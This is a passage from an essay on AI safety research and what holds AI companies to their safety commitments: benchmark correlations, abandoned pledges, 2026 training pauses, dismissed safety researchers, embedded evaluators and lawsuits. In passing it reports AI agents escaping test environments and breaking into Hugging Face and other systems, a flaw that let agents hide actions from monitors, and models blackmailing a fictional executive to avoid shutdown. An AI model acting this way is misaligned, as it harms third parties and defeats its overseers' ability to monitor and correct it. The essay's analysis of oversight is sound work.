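3. Rank the models on both scores and calculate how well the two rankings agree. A correlation of 1 means that they match exactly, 0 means no relationship, and –1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

More capable models scored as safer on benchmarks that included tests of human preference, truthfulness and knowledge of ethics. These scores also rose with the computing power used in training, so a company could improve them simply by building a larger model. Measures of social bias followed capability much less closely. More capable models scored as less safe on tests of dangerous knowledge, because greater knowledge of biology includes greater knowledge of pathogens.

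How a benchmark is scored can decide the result. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and averages over all questions, so lower is better. A weak model that gets half its answers right and always says it is 50% sure scores 0.25, while a strong model that gets 90% right and always says it is 90% sure scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the strong model scores much better because the Brier score also improves when a model knows more of the answers. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score followed capability very closely, while a measure of calibration error alone did so only weakly.

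A high correlation therefore makes a rising score poor evidence of safety work. The property still matters, since a model that tells fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the cause. Safety training, rather than size, could also explain the improvement, because the companies that train the largest models tend to do the most safety training.

A low correlation proves even less, because a benchmark that assigned scores at random would pass the test. The test can rule out a measure of safety, but someone still has to argue that the remaining measures capture something dangerous.

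Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve by itself. This partly answers Marks's view that the line between alignment and capabilities was never real. Even if the line is blurred in theory, researchers can measure how much of the progress on a given benchmark would probably have come anyway. This is also relevant to the choice of questions, because when a benchmark improves with each larger model, a company gets good news to publish without extra work.

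The 2024 results are for models that are now old, and the same correlations may not hold today. But researchers still depend heavily on benchmarks. According to Silva, 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. One researcher at a company complained to Bo and colleagues that people make up a "totally arbitrary" scale from 0 to 100, and then everyone works to raise the number.

### What outsiders lack

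Companies have a good reply to much of this criticism, which is that they can do work nobody else can because they have the models, the data and many of the best researchers. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, report that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. In 2021 the American government gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Bo and colleagues interviewed some researchers who distrusted company research but still acknowledged the value of its data and talent.

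People inside the companies may understand AI better than academics do. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, one researcher described scepticism as part of academic culture, while company staff remembered earlier sceptical arguments that had turned out false. Other participants pointed out that companies answer to investors instead of reviewers and have reason to exaggerate. Some noticed that "deep believers" in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. If so, the two groups' views would grow further apart even if nobody changed their mind, and people in each would find more agreement among their colleagues.

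Access to data explains why so much safety research happens in companies, but not which topics they publish on. Only OpenAI has a full record of how people use ChatGPT, and other companies have the same exclusive access to data on their own products. If data decided what researchers study, companies should lead research on AI in use, but their share of published work was lowest on misinformation and medicine. They may well study these subjects privately, since any company with hundreds of millions of users has staff who look for abuse. Strauss and colleagues think lawsuits and competition discourage publication, which fits the evidence but is hard to confirm from outside.

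Companies have sometimes cooperated with research into the harms of their products. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a randomised trial in which about a thousand people used a chatbot for four weeks, to see how it affected loneliness and dependence. This was a substantial study of the kind of harm that Chalkidis and Søgaard found missing, but it depended on a company's willingness to take part. Social media researchers have learned how quickly that can change. Facebook restricted outside access to its data in 2018, and X ended free access in 2023.

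Strauss and colleagues propose requiring AI companies to give outsiders access to usage records. Verified academics would receive limited samples with private details protected, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would get some legal protection in return. The proposal leaves hard problems open, including how to protect users whose conversations contain medical or sexual details, but it addresses the right shortage, which is data. Governments are already paying for shared computers, such as Britain's Isambard-AI and an American pilot programme, which let universities run larger experiments but don't hold the conversations people have with commercial chatbots.

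## What holds AI companies to the safety commitments they adopt

AI companies adopted research methods from the safety movement, and they also set up safety teams, published policies on dangerous capabilities and promised to let outsiders check their work. These commitments are easy to keep until they interfere with a training run or a product launch. When that happens, a company may still keep them because of its own policy, its staff, outside evaluators or the law.

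| | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What a breach costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Mostly the company | Criticism |
| Staff | Nobody; employees use their own judgement | Employees, as far as they can see | Resignations and bad publicity |
| Outside evaluators | The company and the evaluator, by contract | The evaluator | A critical report |
| Law | Legislatures | Regulators, state attorneys general and courts | Fines, lost profits and court orders |

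### Promises a company can rewrite

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, which would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Christiano had hoped RLHF would lead to a similar question. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike, and the company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

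OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI doubled its total every year, the team's share would fall to 2.5% after three years. Outsiders could not check whether the company kept the promise because they didn't know the total or how managers divided it, whereas organic inspectors can ask to see receipts.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received close to the 20% of computing power it was promised and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was moving the team's members into its other research groups to extend their work's reach. That is a reasonable argument, since other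 teams can easily ignore a separate safety team, but the move also left outsiders with no team or budget to ask about. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and OpenAI suffered few other consequences for breaking its promise.

OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, moving its six or seven members to other jobs. The company called this a routine reorganisation and said the team had existed to help employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission. If so, disbanding it mattered much less than disbanding the Superalignment team.

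Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and listed the safeguards each level needed. The company's main promise was to pause development if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

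Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also said it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped.

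These are serious arguments, and a pledge that the company would break under pressure is worth little. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. The pledge was always going to matter most when one of them was close behind, and the new policy makes an exception for that case.

The rewritten policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and outsiders review some of them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the part of the February report about AI systems that automate AI research. It then published an updated review, based on changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on how the two versions differed. It also promised a further review if the final report changed in ways that affected its opinions. Readers can therefore see that an outsider's questions led to changes in the company's argument,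 which they couldn't see under the old pledge. However, the old pledge was supposed to stop training runs, which a review doesn't do.

### The pauses of 2026

Later in the same year, both companies did hold back some of their work.

| When | What the company held back | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused part of its frontier training for two weeks | In July its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
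| Summer | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, the *Wall Street Journal* reported | In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority |

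These decisions are evidence that a frontier company will sometimes slow down. In August OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). But all four decisions followed an incident or a failed test that the company could not easily explain to customers, courts or the public. An AI agent that breaks into other people's servers is a legal and commercial danger to the company that runs it, so stopping it is in the company's interest. The old pledges were meant for a harder case, in which the model sells well, nothing has gone wrong yet, and most of the danger falls on other people.

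The pauses were also short. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more than any of them, because OpenAI gave up the income from a finished product. But customers who give an agent access to their files and accounts don't want it to exceed its authority, so here too safety and sales favored the same decision.

OpenAI decided for itself when to end the September pause in training. Before ending it, the company set teams of its own AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. According to the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, escaped, and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its networks and resumed training on 1 October. The exercise also helped people outside the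 company, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses.

The public learned about the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had published the results of a review from earlier in the year. It found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two nonprofits it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing embarrassing findings. Still, outsiders had no way to confirm before 1 October that training was safe to resume.

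### What employees can do

Many safety researchers joined AI companies hoping to influence them from inside. Employees have shown that they can force a frontier company to change course, but at OpenAI in November 2023 they used that power to reverse a decision by the board, whose job was to hold the chief executive to the company's mission. The board had fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

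Safety researchers have more often resigned one at a time than together. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed these agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. His refusal made it easier for people who left later to speak, but a resignation also removes someone who could notice the company breaking its commitments.

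In the summer of 2026, employees of several companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes her guess that this was 8–10% of all staff at the frontier companies. Many of the signatories must have worked on something other than safety. A documentary cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* puts the number of people focused on AI safety at fewer than 200. Even if the true number were three times that, they would be a minority of the signatories.

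In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace himself, after researchers had left his company and spoken publicly about the danger. As the first step, he proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman quickly agreed. The petition probably helped make this possible, but its signatories had asked the government to control the speed of development, and the companies began with inspections they could arrange themselves. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October companies were presenting evaluators as a guardrail that would not slow development.

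### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking its intellectual property.

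Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that text for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak had argued for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models this way. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

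OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising concerns. In its full statement, included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI agreed with the letter that keeping models open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, including itself.

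The company has not said publicly what the further breach was, so outsiders cannot judge the case. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and often criticises OpenAI, says most outside commentators believed the researchers. Both accounts could be partly true, because people who brief an outside investigator handle sensitive information every day and can easily break even a reasonable rule about sharing it. Balesni reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for pulling back from METR, but the two signed a new agreement in November.

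People can also act before they join a company. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo wants people to demand honest public conversations about how safety researchers helped speed up AI, and to use the answers to decide whom to work for and fund. He blames the movement's failure to do this earlier on fear of criticising powerful people. While writing, he found that he had once downvoted a post criticising the movement's silence about AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. His remedy would have been more powerful around 2017, when companies could not easily have found others to do the work.

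### Campaigners who want a halt

Other campaigners reject the companies' agenda. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. PauseAI, which started the same year in the Netherlands, organises protests and lobbies for an international treaty. A smaller group, Stop AI, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. MIRI, which once planned to build a safe superintelligence itself, now argues for a worldwide halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made that case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

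Companies cannot easily absorb a demand to halt, because meeting it would require them to stop building larger models. They can hire alignment researchers, publish risk reports and give evaluators desks without stopping. The campaign against chlorine also made a demand that could not be met in part, and it won almost nothing.

The campaigners and Anthropic both think that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to somebody less careful. The campaigners conclude that governments must stop everyone at once, and Anthropic concludes that it should continue while it argues for coordination. They disagree mostly about what a company should do until a treaty exists, and a treaty does not look close. President Trump has praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing", according to the CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*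 (2026).

Campaigners who refuse to work with companies also depend on other people's evidence. At a UN conference in July 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that AI systems were blackmailing and deceiving people in tests, and a PauseAI organiser shared his warning online. The best-known blackmail experiments came from Anthropic. In tests it published in 2025, models threatened a fictional executive who planned to shut them down. Campaigners would have had less evidence to quote if safety researchers had all stayed out of the companies.

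### Grades from outside

Since companies seldom check one another in public, the Future of Life Institute publishes a regular AI Safety Index. The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 edition, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and failed, as did DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

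The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". This is the index's most useful finding, because anyone can check it by comparing the companies' old and new policies.

The grades are harder to interpret. Reviewers worked mainly from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies completed. The three companies that failed were among the four that did not reply. A company that ignores a safety survey may well be careless about safety, but not replying also gives reviewers less evidence to credit. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, since its customers adjust the models and add their own safeguards. That fairly describes how businesses use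 such models, but it doesn't address customers who remove the safeguards.

The publisher has its own position on AI risk. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index was released that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", and its panel included Russell and others who share his concern. A different panel might have given the same documents higher grades, particularly on existential safety, the industry's weakest category. Tegmark says the survey is already affecting discussions inside the companies and that few of them were willing to take part at first. Companies probably dislike getting a low grade, but it carries no direct penalty.

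### Evaluators with desks

An index can only grade companies on what they disclose, so evaluators want to work inside them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders used to receive a model shortly before its release, too late to catch some of the worst problems. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, arose earlier in development. Risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by questioning a finished model. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, had a stake because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

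At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large technology companies signed an accord at the White House, pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and doesn't settle how much an evaluator may see. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting carried by CNA.

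Anthropic later became more flexible. In October it gave METR the widest access of any evaluator so far, and it has reached narrower agreements with others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants trusted outsiders to study the evidence and publish their conclusions. OpenAI followed on 16 November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo are among the most detailed.

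| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Selected models, training data, test results and records of suspicious behaviour |
| What they cannot see | Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture | Staff messages on Slack |
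| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Reply to redactions | METR can question them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it when used inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts in the records is reassuring only if the monitors would have noticed one. A single confirmed attempt would refute the third claim.

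OpenAI's terms are strictest about conversations with staff, the subject of the October dismissals. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it another way, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

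Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also criticised the lack of access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

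In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the November agreements fall short of that standard, although he welcomes them and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. He notes that the company linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord came after the pledge and was vaguer and easier to meet. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also reports the link to the accord.

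The four assessors also have very different jobs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed, and will choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this sounds like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests its people value their independence.

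Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But its first named evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, working through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since 2025. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators said that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. METR is a better choice by that standard. Organic certification has a similar conflict of interest because the farmer picks and pays the certifier, but there the government writes the rule and can withdraw the certifier's accreditation.

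METR's contract is also atypical. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews a chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

Evaluators have so far gained mainly the right to inspect companies' work and publish their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. A company could accept a critical report and keep training. OpenAI's first reports will be more informative if they include something the company would have preferred to leave out.

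### What the law adds

A law can hold a company to a commitment it no longer wants to keep. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore still drop a pledge such as its promise to pause. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

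The act also protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it probably doesn't cover conversations with a private organisation such as METR.

The EU's AI Act carries much larger penalties. It requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million, which could influence a decision about a product launch in a way that $1 million could not.

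The most serious legal test in the United States so far relies on older, more general laws. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta says the attack was one of 80 known incidents and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, and said it had investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards.

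*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, if the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, but far higher if it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state calls dangerous, and wants a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order could matter more than the money. The lawsuit may also bring out evidence that embedded evaluators cannot reach, since a court can compel a company to hand over internal messages.

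Bonta argues in part that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. If he wins on that point, a voluntary commitment will become partly enforceable once a company advertises it, without any new AI law. The Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating the AI industry, can also act against deceptive claims. OpenAI's lawyers might then reasonably advise it to promise less. California's transparency act limits how far a company can retreat by requiring large developers to publish some kind of safety framework, but it lets them decide how much risk to accept.
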